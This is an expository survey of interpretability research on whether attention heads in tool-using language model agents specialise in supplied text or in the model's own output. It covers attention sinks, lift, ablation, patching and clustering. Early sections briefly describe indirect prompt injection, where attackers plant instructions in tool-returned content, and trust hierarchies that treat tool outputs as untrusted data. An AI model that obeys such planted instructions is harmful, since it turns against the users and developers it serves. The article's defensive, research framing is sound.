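# Functional specialisation of attention heads in tool-using language model agents

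## Attention heads and the text an agent reads and writes

An attention head is one of many small units that run in parallel inside each layer of a transformer language model and copy information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. A language model agent is such a model connected to tools. It can request a web search, a database query or a shell command, receive the result as text, and continue. The text the model reads therefore comes partly from a developer, a user and various tools, and partly from the model itself. Researchers have asked whether some heads specialise in the supplied text and others in the text the model writes. The answer matters for safety because attackers can hide instructions in the text that tools return.

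### What one head computes

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written. A layer writes twice. Its heads each add a vector, and then an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time, adds another. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, express this, leaving out normalisation, as two additions:

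x′ = x + Σₕ headₕ(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It draws the next token from the resulting probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

Only the heads move information between positions. At the current position a head computes a query vector q. At that position and every earlier one it computes a key and a value. It then scores each key against the query and averages the values by those scores:

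head output = softmax(qKᵀ/√d) V O

Here K and V are matrices of the stacked keys and values, d is the length of the query (often 64 or 128), and O is the output projection, a matrix that maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. A causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones. The softmax turns scores into positive weights that add to one. For instance, scaled scores of 4, 2 and 0 become weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

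The formula contains two separate operations. The query-key circuit, made from the query and key matrices, sets the weights that determine which tokens the head attends to. The output-value circuit, made from the value and output matrices, determines what an attended token adds to the stream. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the split with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In their simplified models, which have no MLP blocks, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. The split also produces odd errors in very small models. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because separate factors determine which token it attends to and how that token affects the output.

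A map of attention weights shows only the query-key half of a head's computation, which determines where the head attends but not what it writes. Two heads might each put 90% of their attention on a tool's output, but one might copy a number from it while the other adds only a signal that a result has arrived.

Because a head's attention weights must add up to one, it has no direct way of attending to nothing. If it gives each of three tokens a score of −10, the softmax still assigns each a weight of one third. Trained models work around this with attention sinks, positions that absorb a lot of weight but contribute very little. The usual sink is the first token. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that a sink must both receive heavy attention and carry little information. Full stops and newlines often meet both conditions.

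In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the first token, whose value vector is so short that the head's output barely changes the residual stream. The researchers argue that attending to the first token in this way stops information from mixing too freely. As evidence, they showed that changing one word of a prompt disturbed the model's internal vectors far more when the usual beginning-of-sequence token was missing.

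Barbero and colleagues report that in Llama 405B almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt lands on the first token. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B while the model read four novels, and found that 60 per cent of the raw attention went to sinks overall, and 84 per cent in one early layer.

Attention sinks can make measurements of an agent's attention misleading. The first token is at the start of the supplied text, and newlines occur throughout prompts and tool definitions, so adding up the attention on supplied tokens would make an idle head appear to be processing the system prompt. Some newer models weaken sinks by design, with gates on the heads' outputs (Qwen3-Next) or a learned sink outside the text (GPT-OSS). The learned sink is at best a partial fix. In tests described in *MiniMax Sparse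 Attention* (2026), the first token still drew substantial attention in several heads, and the developers left the learned sink out of their final design.

### An agent's context as one stream

Hugging Face's programming guide *Tool use* shows what an agent's context contains through a worked example. A developer gives a weather bot two functions, one for temperature and one for wind speed, and a user asks how warm it is in Paris. The model cannot run a function itself, so it writes out a request. Outside code executes the request and appends the result, and the model continues from there. The table follows this example but adds a line of reasoning before the call, since many agents produce one.

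| Span | Content | Who put it there | External or own | May its instructions direct the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Answer weather questions in the local unit | Developer | External | Yes |
| Tool definitions | Names, arguments and descriptions of the two functions | Developer | External | Yes, if the developer wrote or checked them |
| User request | A question about the temperature in Paris | User | External | Yes, within the limits of the system prompt |
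| Reasoning | The temperature function fits; France uses Celsius | Model | Own | No authority of its own |
| Tool call | The function's name, with "Paris, France" and "celsius" | Model | Own | No authority of its own |
| Tool output | The number 22 | Outside code | External | No |
| Answer | A sentence giving 22°C | Model | Own | No authority of its own |

Software flattens all of this into a single sequence of tokens before the model processes it. It uses a chat template, a fixed format of special tokens and role names that marks where each message begins and who sent it. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* notes that different models expect very different formats. The role names come from the application. The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), which sets out how its models should behave, specified that the application always sets a message's role while the model generates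 the content of its replies. The marker that opens the model's turn is therefore an external token, even though the model wrote everything after it.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *VERLTOOL*, a framework for training tool-using models, that joining a model's call and the tool's reply before tokenising them can merge characters from both into a single token.

The fourth column of the table records provenance, here only whether the model generated the tokens. The fifth records trust, which divides the text differently. According to OpenAI's *instruction hierarchy challenge*, the company trains its models to rank system instructions above developer instructions, developer above user, and user above tool. The highest and lowest ranks therefore both belong to external text. Trust can also vary within a message. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule from the 2024 Model Spec that treats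 text in quotation marks, file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data by default, whoever sends them. When a user pastes in an e-mail and asks for a summary, the request is trusted more than the e-mail.

The model's own tokens do not fit neatly into the ranking either. If the model copies a sentence from a web page into its reasoning, the model wrote the copy, but the copy is no more trustworthy than the page. Even a set of heads that perfectly separated external tokens from the model's own would group the system prompt with a malicious web page, because both are external.

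*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that many applications combine developer instructions and third-party data in one context with no reliable way of keeping them apart. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, in which they plant an instruction in content that an agent will retrieve during an ordinary task, hoping the agent will obey it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying fault as a mismatch of authority: the author of a web page may decide what it contains, but that gives them no right to redefine the user's task.

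### Reading, producing and three separate claims

Attention heads cannot literally be divided into readers, which take in the supplied text, and producers, which help to write the reply. Every head reads from some positions and writes to another. Every head also runs at every position, both while the model processes a tool's output and while it composes an answer. Composing an answer requires reading earlier text. To write "22" in its answer, the weather bot has to fetch the number from the tool output. For the "°C" that follows, it could draw on the word "celsius" in its own call or on the system prompt's rule about local units.

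A head that attends to a token the model wrote may still pick up information from elsewhere in the context. By the middle layers, the residual stream at any position already contains information that earlier heads copied from other positions. For example, a head that attends to the last word of the model's reasoning may be retrieving something the tool returned, which an earlier head copied there.

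Distance also makes it harder to tell whether a head responds to authorship. Oskin found that about half of the non-sink attention in Mistral-7B went to the current token and the 64 before it. In an agent, a head with this pattern would attend almost entirely to own tokens deep in a long stretch of reasoning, and almost entirely to external ones just after a long tool output, because those tokens are nearby.

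A more careful version of the idea is that at the positions where the model generates text, some heads attend to external tokens more than one would expect, and the model depends on them for using those tokens. That already contains two claims, and the talk of readers and producers adds another:

- *Preference.* The head's attention falls on one kind of token more than the amount of such text in the context would predict. The measures for this are attention share and lift.
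- *Causal role.* The head's work changes what the model does, so that switching it off, or replacing its output with the output from another run, alters the behaviour.
- *Clean division.* Heads fall into distinct kinds, with few in between.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compared how much attention flowed from a set of marker tokens to different parts of a prompt with how much each component mattered causally. Attention indicated the importance of whole layers fairly well but was a poor guide for single heads. Removing a head can also fail to reveal its contribution. Elhage and colleagues point out that one head may duplicate another's work, in which case removing either could leave the behaviour intact.

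The claim that heads divide cleanly by function is the hardest to support. Oskin sorted the non-sink attention of each head into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current word. The median head's leading operation accounted for only 23 per cent of this attention. By his criterion, one of the 1,024 heads was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. Counting attention to distant function words as a separate operation moved some heads from diffuse to mixed but changed the overall result little.

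Diffuse heads can still have dependable functions. Oskin selected the sixteen heads that best predicted the next token by copying from an earlier occurrence of the current word. Thirteen of them, all between layers 15 and 22, were selected on both halves of his material. He used novels, where every token is external, so his results cannot show how heads treat tokens the model generated itself. They do make it more likely that heads have overlapping tendencies than that they fall into two distinct groups.

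### Why training might still pull them apart

The way developers train agents gives good reason to expect some specialisation. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model does on its target tokens. In the first phase, pretraining, every token of ordinary text is a target. In agent training, the targets are usually only the reasoning, calls and answers that the model is supposed to write. Developers mask the other tokens, so tool outputs stay in the context but contribute nothing to the loss. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) states the rule as "never train on tokens the model didn't write". The practice is common enough that Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, lists modified chat templates that mark the model's spans for this purpose, covering families from LLaMA 3 to Qwen3.6.

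Developers usually justify the mask as a way to keep training stable. Tool outputs do not come from the model being trained, and Jiang and colleagues note that including them can destabilise reinforcement learning, the phase in which the model learns from rewards on its own attempts. *Tool-Star* (2025) reports that when its developers removed the mask from a 3-billion-parameter model learning to use several tools, the reward quickly collapsed to −1. Earlier work with a single tool had not shown this failure.

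Masking tool outputs from the loss means the model is not trained to predict them, but it still learns to use them. The loss on the model's next action depends on what the attention heads retrieve from the tool output, so training still shapes the keys and values at those positions.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, measured what this does during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates recorded runs. They used 50,000 runs of terminal agents, with tool output making up about 45 per cent of the tokens, and wrote the loss as

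L = −(Σₐ log p + λ Σₒ log p) / (Nₐ + λNₒ)

where a marks the agent's tokens, o marks the tool-output tokens, N counts each kind and p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Setting λ to 0 yields the usual masked training; setting it to 1 trains on both kinds equally. At intervals they computed two gradients, the directions in which each kind of token would push the weights. At the start the two largely agreed, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Within 10 to 20 steps, out of 781, the similarity had dropped to the level of noise. Under masked training the tool-output gradient grew to about 41 times the size of the other, a sign that the model had fitted its own actions closely and left the tools' replies unfitted. It ended up predicting tool output worse than the model they had started from.

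That is the best support for the masking argument, but it has limits. Reinforcement learning with the same kind of mask seems to have a milder effect. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, tested models on 2,168 recorded terminal runs and found that standard reinforcement learning barely changed how well they predicted tool output. Developers can also choose not to mask tool outputs. When Shrivastava and colleagues added a small loss on them, an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on a hard terminal benchmark rose from 2.70 to 5.17 per cent. That gain may not have come from better prediction of tool outputs. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, used a broadly similar kind of training but replaced the true tool outputs with mismatched ones, so the reward carried no information about the environment. The agents still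 came to solve a wider range of tasks.

The larger gap is that Zhang and colleagues compared gradients for the whole model, not for individual heads. A single head has enough weights to change in many independent directions at once, so two nearly unrelated gradients could update the same heads. The heads were also pretrained with every token as a target, so masking during agent training can only reshape specialisation that already exists.

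## Measuring what a head reads and sorting heads into groups

The simplest measure of a head's preference is its attention share. At a position where the model is about to write a token, it is the sum of the weights that the head gives to every token in a chosen set S, such as all the tool-output tokens:

share(S) = Σ aⱼ, over all tokens j in S

Here aⱼ is the head's weight on token j. Researchers usually average the share over many positions. A large share may only mean that the set is large, so lift divides it by the fraction of the context that the set occupies:

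lift(S) = share(S) / (|S| / N)

where |S| is the number of tokens in the set and N the number in the whole context. A lift of 1 means the head shows no preference. *MUX* (2026), a method for training models to reason in latent tokens instead of written words, comes with an analysis that uses this formula for attention in the last layer. Just before the answer, the latent tokens had a lift of 0.633, against 0.295 under a rival method called CODI. That is about twice as much attention, but still less than the tokens' proportional amount.

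Suppose an agent's context has 2,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are tool output and 400 were written by the model. A head that puts 60 per cent of its attention on the tool output has a lift of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which is barely a preference. A head that puts 60 per cent on the model's own tokens has a lift of 0.6/0.2 = 3. Lift cannot exceed N/|S|, which is 2 for the tool output and 5 for the model's own tokens, so lifts for different kinds of text are not quite on the same scale.

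Both measures need a separate value for each head. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) divides a model's context into visual tokens, prompt tokens and previously generated tokens, which is close to the division needed here, but it averages their shares of attention over all heads and layers. With this averaging, one head that reads only the prompt and another that reads only generated text give the same result as two heads that each split their attention evenly between the two.

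### Sinks, distance and length

Attention sinks distort both measures. For example, a head might put 80 per cent of its attention on the first token, 16 per cent on tool output and 4 per cent on own tokens. In the example context, its lifts for tool output and own tokens are 0.32 and 0.2, so it seems to avoid both. Dropping the first token and rescaling the rest to add up to 100 per cent gives shares of 80 and 20 per cent and lifts of 1.6 and 1, which shows that the head favours tool output when it attends to anything beyond the first token.

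Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, show that this choice can reverse a comparison between heads. Their example has three heads and three tokens, the first of which is a sink:

| Share of attention on | Head P | Head Q | Head R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sink | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Token a | 8% | 24% | 2% |
| Token b | 2% | 6% | 8% |

P and Q both divide their remaining attention four to one in favour of a, while R divides it four to one against. Yet cosine similarity, a standard measure on which 1 means the same direction, is higher between P and R (0.996) than between P and Q (0.969), because P and R share a large sink. Without the sink, the similarity between P and R falls to 0.47 and that between P and Q rises to 1. Across ten trained models, dropping the sink reversed between 17 and 47 per cent of such comparisons, with the highest rates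 in the Llama models, where sinks are strongest. The researchers also repeated a well-known clustering of the 144 heads of BERT, an older language model, with and without the sink. The two sets of groups agreed hardly better than chance.

Leaving the sink out of attention patterns is not always right either. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of a model's heads that looked most redundant and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text worse. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 15 to 2,094 when they chose the heads by full attention patterns, but only to 70 when they left out the sink. In Pythia-1.4B, leaving out the sink gave the worse result, with a perplexity of 593 compared with 33 for full patterns. The amount of attention a head gives to the sink evidently carries information in some models, so it is safest to record it separately.

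Researchers must also decide which tokens count as sinks. In his study of Mistral-7B, Oskin excluded the first 64 positions, all newlines and any token that received more than 5 per cent of a window's attention. This rule is sensible for novels, but an agent's first 64 tokens may contain the developer's main instructions, and excluding them would remove part of what a study of agents is meant to measure.

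Distance can produce an even more convincing false result. Suppose a head gives half its attention to the nearest 65 tokens, regardless of who wrote them, and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 1,935. (Sixty-five is roughly the average that Oskin found after excluding sinks.) If the model has just written its own 400 tokens, this head gives them 0.5 + 0.5 × 335/1,935, or 59 per cent of its attention. The lift is 2.9, almost the same as for the head above that seemed to specialise in own tokens. If the 1,000-token tool output has just arrived instead, the same head has a lift of 0.5 for own tokens and 1.5 for tool output.

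To control for distance, one can compare the average weight on an external token with the average weight on an own token within the same band, such as 100 to 200 positions back, and repeat this for other bands. Long agent runs suit this method well because calls and replies alternate. Another option is to group heads by reach first. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) sorts heads into local and global ones by how far back they attend on average, and a test for authorship could then compare heads within each group.

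The length of a tool's reply affects lift because some heads look up a single item. A head that fetches one number might put 60 per cent of its attention on the reply whether the reply has 1,000 tokens or 100. In the example, shortening the reply would raise the head's lift from 1.2 to 6.6, although the head does the same work. Comparisons between transcripts therefore need replies of similar length.

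Even after all these corrections, it is unclear whether a head responds to who wrote a passage or to what it contains, because tool outputs tend to be full of numbers and brackets, while reasoning is mostly sentences. The most direct control places the same passage once in a tool's reply and once in the model's own turn, at the same distance from the position being measured. If attention changes, the wording cannot be the cause. A null result is harder to interpret, since a passage pasted into the model's turn may be nothing like what the model would have written there.

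### Testing whether a head matters

Attention share and lift describe where a head attends. To find out whether the model depends on that head, researchers intervene on it. The simplest intervention is ablation, which switches off the head's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over some body of text (mean-ablation). According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), both methods remove the part of the output that depends on the input, but mean-ablation keeps the average and is the more conservative choice. Removing any group of heads may do some damage, so a proper test also removes the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison.

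In an unusually thorough example, *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) had Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 heads, assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The prompt contained the summary and all 5,651 candidate codes, and the model reasoned in writing before and between the codes it named. A code such as N18.9 starts with a letter for its chapter, a broad clinical area, and the model writes that letter as a single token. This let Saha Roy measure each decision as a margin, the score of the letter the model wrote minus the combined score of the competing letters.

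Mean-ablating the eight most important heads removed 62 per cent of the margin in the median case, whereas ablating eight random heads removed nothing. Ablating the top 40 removed 124 per cent, so the model then preferred a different letter. The same procedure still flagged 309 heads as helping and 282 as hindering when it was run with a random letter as the target, at places in the prose where the model was not choosing a code. Some heads matter almost everywhere, and this background was subtracted before ranking heads for a particular decision.

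Activation patching asks the opposite question, whether a few heads are enough to bring a behaviour about. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies chosen activations from one run into the other. Saha Roy copied heads' outputs from one patient's summary into another's, where the model had chosen a different chapter, and computed

recovery = (margin with the copied heads − margin without) / (margin with all heads copied − margin without)

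The top eight heads restored 67 per cent of the original decision, and eight random ones restored none. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar swap, one head at a time, between requests that call for different tools. In Gemma 3 4B, two heads in the middle of the network had the largest effects.

A third method, direct logit attribution, requires no intervention. Since the residual stream is a sum, the model's final score for a token is also a sum, apart from normalisation, and each head contributes one term:

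contribution of head h to token t = headₕ · uₜ

where uₜ is the vector the model uses to score token t. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) uses this to find candidate heads in Qwen3-8B. Three late heads support the token that opens a tool call more strongly when a user asks for an action than when the user asks for an analysis. The method is cheap because one run yields a figure for every head, but it misses whatever a head does by way of later layers.

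None of this links a head's effect to the tokens it attends to. Saha Roy's experiment comes about as close to doing so as anything in this literature. It removed chosen tokens from a single head's softmax and left the other heads unchanged. When the model is choosing between a code and a similar one, the 11th head in layer 30 puts a third of its attention on earlier mentions of the similar code. Blocking those mentions removed the head's whole effect in the median case, and blocking the same number of tokens from other codes removed none of it.

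Even so, the test did not settle what the head takes from those tokens. The margin fell by about the same amount whether Saha Roy replaced the earlier mention in the text with meaningless filler or with a different code. The head may respond to the identity of the similar code, or the edit may simply have disrupted the text.

### From single heads to groups

To sort heads, researchers describe each one with a list of numbers called a feature vector. For an agent, the vector might include the head's sink share, its average distance and its distance-matched preference for the system prompt, the tool definitions, the tool outputs and the model's own tokens. Researchers rescale the features so that none dominates, then use an algorithm to group heads with similar vectors.

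K-means is a common way to sort heads into groups. The researcher picks a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the heads. It assigns every head to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its heads, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses k-means to sort heads of ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, into three groups, one of which has only seven heads.

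K-means returns k groups whether or not the heads form any. A common check is the silhouette score, which for each head is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 indicates a clear group, and a score near 0 means that the head lies on a border. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) reports average scores between 0.07 and 0.14 for the heads of two vision transformers, at every number of groups from two to ten. The broad separation of the last layers appeared on both image collections in the study, but the finer assignments changed from one to the other. Those models process images, so the scores say little about language models directly. They do show how easily an algorithm can draw borders through a continuum.

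Depth in the network may also produce spurious groups. When *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) mapped the activation patterns of heads from several models into one space, the heads clustered by depth. Sorting an agent's heads by token source should at least improve on sorting them by layer.

Groups should also replicate on new data. Saha Roy split his patients into random halves 200 times and ranked the heads on each half. The two lists of the top 40 heads for chapter decisions typically shared 38. When he replaced the full list of codes in the prompt with a shorter one, the overlap with the original top 40 fell to 31. A ranking that is stable across patients can still change with the prompt, so for agents it would be wise to vary the tools and scaffold as well as the task.

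A group of heads can pass a statistical check and still have no function. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) clustered heads that tend to be active together, then ablated whole clusters and compared the effect with ablating matched random heads. In the model OLMoE-1B-7B, one clustering signal stood three standard deviations above what random groupings produce, yet ablation slightly improved the model's loss instead of worsening it. The paper also followed heads through training and found that some mattered before their attention pattern had formed, while others had a sharp pattern but no measurable function. This makes it harder to tell readers from producers, because a sharp pattern of attention to tool output would be the obvious sign to look for.

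If two groups really have separate jobs, removing one should spare the other's. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, trained a classifier on heads' outputs to find those associated with eight functions, among them retrieving information from the context and recalling stored knowledge. They then scaled each group's output down to almost nothing and counted how many answers stayed close to the original:

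| Heads silenced | Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85% | 84% | 75% | 54% |
| Retrieval heads | 8% | 33% | 38% | 58% |
| Recall heads | 75% | 38% | 71% | 30% |

In Qwen3-8B, silencing the retrieval heads and silencing the recall heads had distinct effects, as hoped. In Llama 3.1 8B, silencing the retrieval heads damaged recall even more than silencing the recall heads. Some of the other groups failed this kind of test completely. In Llama 3.2 3B, 80 per cent of arithmetic answers stayed correct after the supposed mathematics heads were silenced, compared with 70 per cent after random heads were silenced.

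### What existing sortings show

Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, sorted the attention heads of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 by which part of the context they attended to. Tokens 0 to 34 were the system prompt, the next 576 were the image, and the rest were the user's instruction and the model's response. They labelled a head visual if its attention to the image was more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer, and a system or text head if its attention to the system prompt or to the text exceeded a fixed threshold. As a causal test, they switched off the top four heads of each type and checked the model's image captions for objects that were not in the picture.

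| Heads switched off | Captions with an invented object | Invented objects among all objects named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.8% |
| Visual | 46.0% | 22.1% |
| System | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Text | 19.0% | 7.2% |
| Random | 20.0% | 7.4% |

The visual heads clearly matter for describing images. The system heads seem to do nothing, and Tang and colleagues conclude that they are largely redundant. Attention sinks are a simpler explanation. The system prompt starts at position 0, the usual sink, and the team did not exclude that position, so idle heads would have counted as system heads. Lift would have made this error worse, because an idle head with 80 per cent of its attention on the first token of a 630-token context has a lift of about 14 for a 35-token system prompt. Caption accuracy was also a poor test of system heads, because it would not show whether the model had stopped following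 its system prompt.

An earlier sorting, from 2024, used training history instead of attention. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. At many points in training they shifted one head's weights slightly at random, kept the rest of the model fixed, and measured how much the loss rose:

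λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*))

Here w* is the current weights, w the shifted weights, ℓ the loss, E the average over many shifts, n the sample size and β a scaling constant. A head whose weights must be set precisely gets a high value. K-means clustering of the resulting curves, one per head, reproduced the types that the team had assigned from the heads' behaviour. These types were heads that attend to the previous token, heads that attend to the current token, induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, and "multigram" heads, which memorise common sequences. Ablation supported a finer distinction between two induction heads, one of which mattered more for text with punctuation and special characters.

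This is the cleanest grouping discussed here, but it comes from a tiny model. The "multigram" label covered every head that didn't fit another type. The method also requires copies of the model saved throughout training.

Oskin's census of Mistral-7B shows how much the result depends on the categories. He sorted heads by fixed rules instead of a clustering algorithm, and with twelve operations as the categories, only one of the 1,024 heads was nearly pure. Labelling every head by its leading operation still gives what looks like a tidy taxonomy: 490 heads read distant content words, 214 the previous token, 208 the tokens 17 to 64 back, 69 the current token, and 43 something else. When he merged the twelve operations into four broad families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local readers, 159 mixed two families, and 674 combined local reading with distant reading. If tokens were divided only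 into external and own, every head would have a majority on one side, and many would look purer than they are.

### Several behaviours in one head

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic for inspecting heads on a broad range of text, which can reveal when one head has several behaviours. One example is a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had identified as measuring the width of lines. It attends from one newline to the previous one, as expected, but also from the second part of a long word to the first, and from the last three digits of a year to the leading 1, though strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. When the team plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours fell into separate clusters. A feature vector that averages over text would place this head between three groups.

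Earlier work had found that a second head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, yet none of the examples that activated it most were of that kind. It seems to pick out whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat. The team's best guess is that this head, unlike the first, has one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced. Studying an agent's heads only on tool-calling transcripts risks both kinds of mistake, since a "tool-output head" may have unrelated jobs elsewhere, or its work on tool output may be a special case of something broader.

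A third example shows that counting attention by token source would miss information that earlier heads have copied between positions. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut this weight to 0.08. Luger and colleagues traced the cause to an earlier head, which had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a".

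Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) report more encouraging results in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They showed a language model samples of a head's attention and asked it to write a short Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. For each head in four models, they then picked the program from the whole collection that best overlapped with the real attention. They calculated overlap by adding up the smaller of the predicted and real weights at every position and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. The median overlap reached 70 per cent on simple children's stories. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average, and the models kept their scores on question-answering tests with 30 to 40 per cent of heads replaced.

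If short programs can replace so many heads, many heads might have simple, nameable functions, but sinks inflate the overlap score. When a head puts a fraction s of its attention on the first token, a program that always attends to the first token scores s/(2 − s). Papamichalis and Ruane measured an average s of 0.86 in Llama-3.2-3B, on different text. At that value, the program would score about 75 per cent.

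The replacement tests are more informative and partly confirm the suspicion. In TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs worked no better than deleting them, and Hayes and colleagues infer that most of these heads were sinks. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, the programs did better than deletion at every level of replacement, so they capture some of what the heads do. Programs from the wrong category did far worse, raising perplexity more than tenfold by the time a tenth of the heads had been replaced. However, the categories overlapped too much to pass the team's own test of separation, and a substantial fraction of heads had no program with an overlap above 60 per cent.

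### The nearest case to an agent

Saha Roy's medical coder comes closest to sorting heads into those that read supplied text and those that read the model's own text. Among the sixteen heads that mattered most for choosing a chapter, he named five "region readers", which pick out the chosen chapter's lines in the supplied list of codes. Six "prose readers" put between 52 and 84 per cent of their attention on the model's written reasoning. The other five fitted neither group well, and he calls the boundary between the two groups and these mixed heads a judgement call.

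Whether a head counts as a region reader or a prose reader can depend on the measure used. The 18th head in layer 26 gives 6 per cent of its attention to the chosen chapter's lines and 48 per cent to the model's own reasoning, so by attention share it would belong with the prose readers. Saha Roy counts it as a region reader because he computes lift within the list of codes only, and there its lift is 6.1. What a head reads also failed to predict whether it supports or opposes the model's choice. The heads that worked most strongly against the choice attended to the chosen chapter's lines almost as selectively as those that supported it, with lifts of 3.1 and 3.5 respectively.

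The two kinds of reading also depend on each other. For about a third of the codes, Saha Roy could get the model to name the right chapter a median of seven tokens before it wrote the letter. The heads responsible at that point were mostly in the middle layers, and they gave 25 per cent of their attention to the discharge summary, against 8 per cent for random heads. Later heads determined the letter, partly by reading the prose. Some of the information that the prose readers take from the model's own text therefore came from the supplied text.

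This model was not an agent, since it called no tools and received all its external text before it began writing. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have clustered a tool-using agent's heads by how they attend to external tokens and the agent's own tokens over whole transcripts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) examines real agent runs, 25 from each benchmark domain. For every reasoning sentence, it records the 128 tokens that each head attended to most, how far back they were and how much the heads overlapped, but not who wrote the tokens. Luger and colleagues also note that work on attention heads has yet to explain long transcripts and how a system prompt guides a model through them.

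## Heads that read the context and heads that supply stored knowledge

A language model can take an answer from its context or recall it from its weights. Researchers have sorted heads by which source they use more thoroughly than by whether the text is external or the model's own, and they have run causal tests on the resulting groups. The two divisions differ, but the first includes heads that an agent needs to use a tool's reply.

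### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy facts out of long texts. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and ask a question that only this sentence answers. While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if the position it attends to most lies in the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is then

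retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

The team averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. Only 3 to 6 per cent of heads qualified, while 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. Chat models and long-context versions had nearly the same retrieval heads as the base models they came from, with correlations above 0.8. Pretraining therefore seems to form these heads, and later training mostly keeps them.

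The 2025 version of the paper reports that masking the top 20 retrieval heads of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lowered its accuracy on the test to 63.6 per cent, compared with 94.7 per cent when 20 random heads were masked. The model still wrote fluent sentences, but they no longer matched the text. When models invented an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

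### Separating context from memory

The retrieval score finds only heads that copy. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly for heads that help a model answer from a passage, and for heads that help it answer from memory. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have 1,024 heads each, and Gemma 2 9B, which has 672.

The researchers began with prompts that reveal where an answer came from. The open-book prompts used NQ-Swap, a set of 4,746 questions with passages in which a false answer replaces the true one. In one passage, Carrie Underwood replaces Louis XIV as the person who expanded the palace of Versailles. A model that answers with her name must have taken it from the passage rather than from memory. The closed-book prompts had no passage, and the researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly.

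For each answer they estimated every head's contribution with AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the score of the answer token and works backwards through the network, at each layer dividing the score among the components that produced it. Unlike direct logit attribution, it also credits a head for what later layers do with its output. The team discarded negative shares and summed the rest over every position i and every dimension k of the head's output z:

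Rₕ(answer) = Σᵢ Σₖ max(0, relevance of zᵢₖ to the answer)

They then compared the two kinds of prompt:

Dₕ = mean Rₕ (open-book) − mean Rₕ (closed-book)

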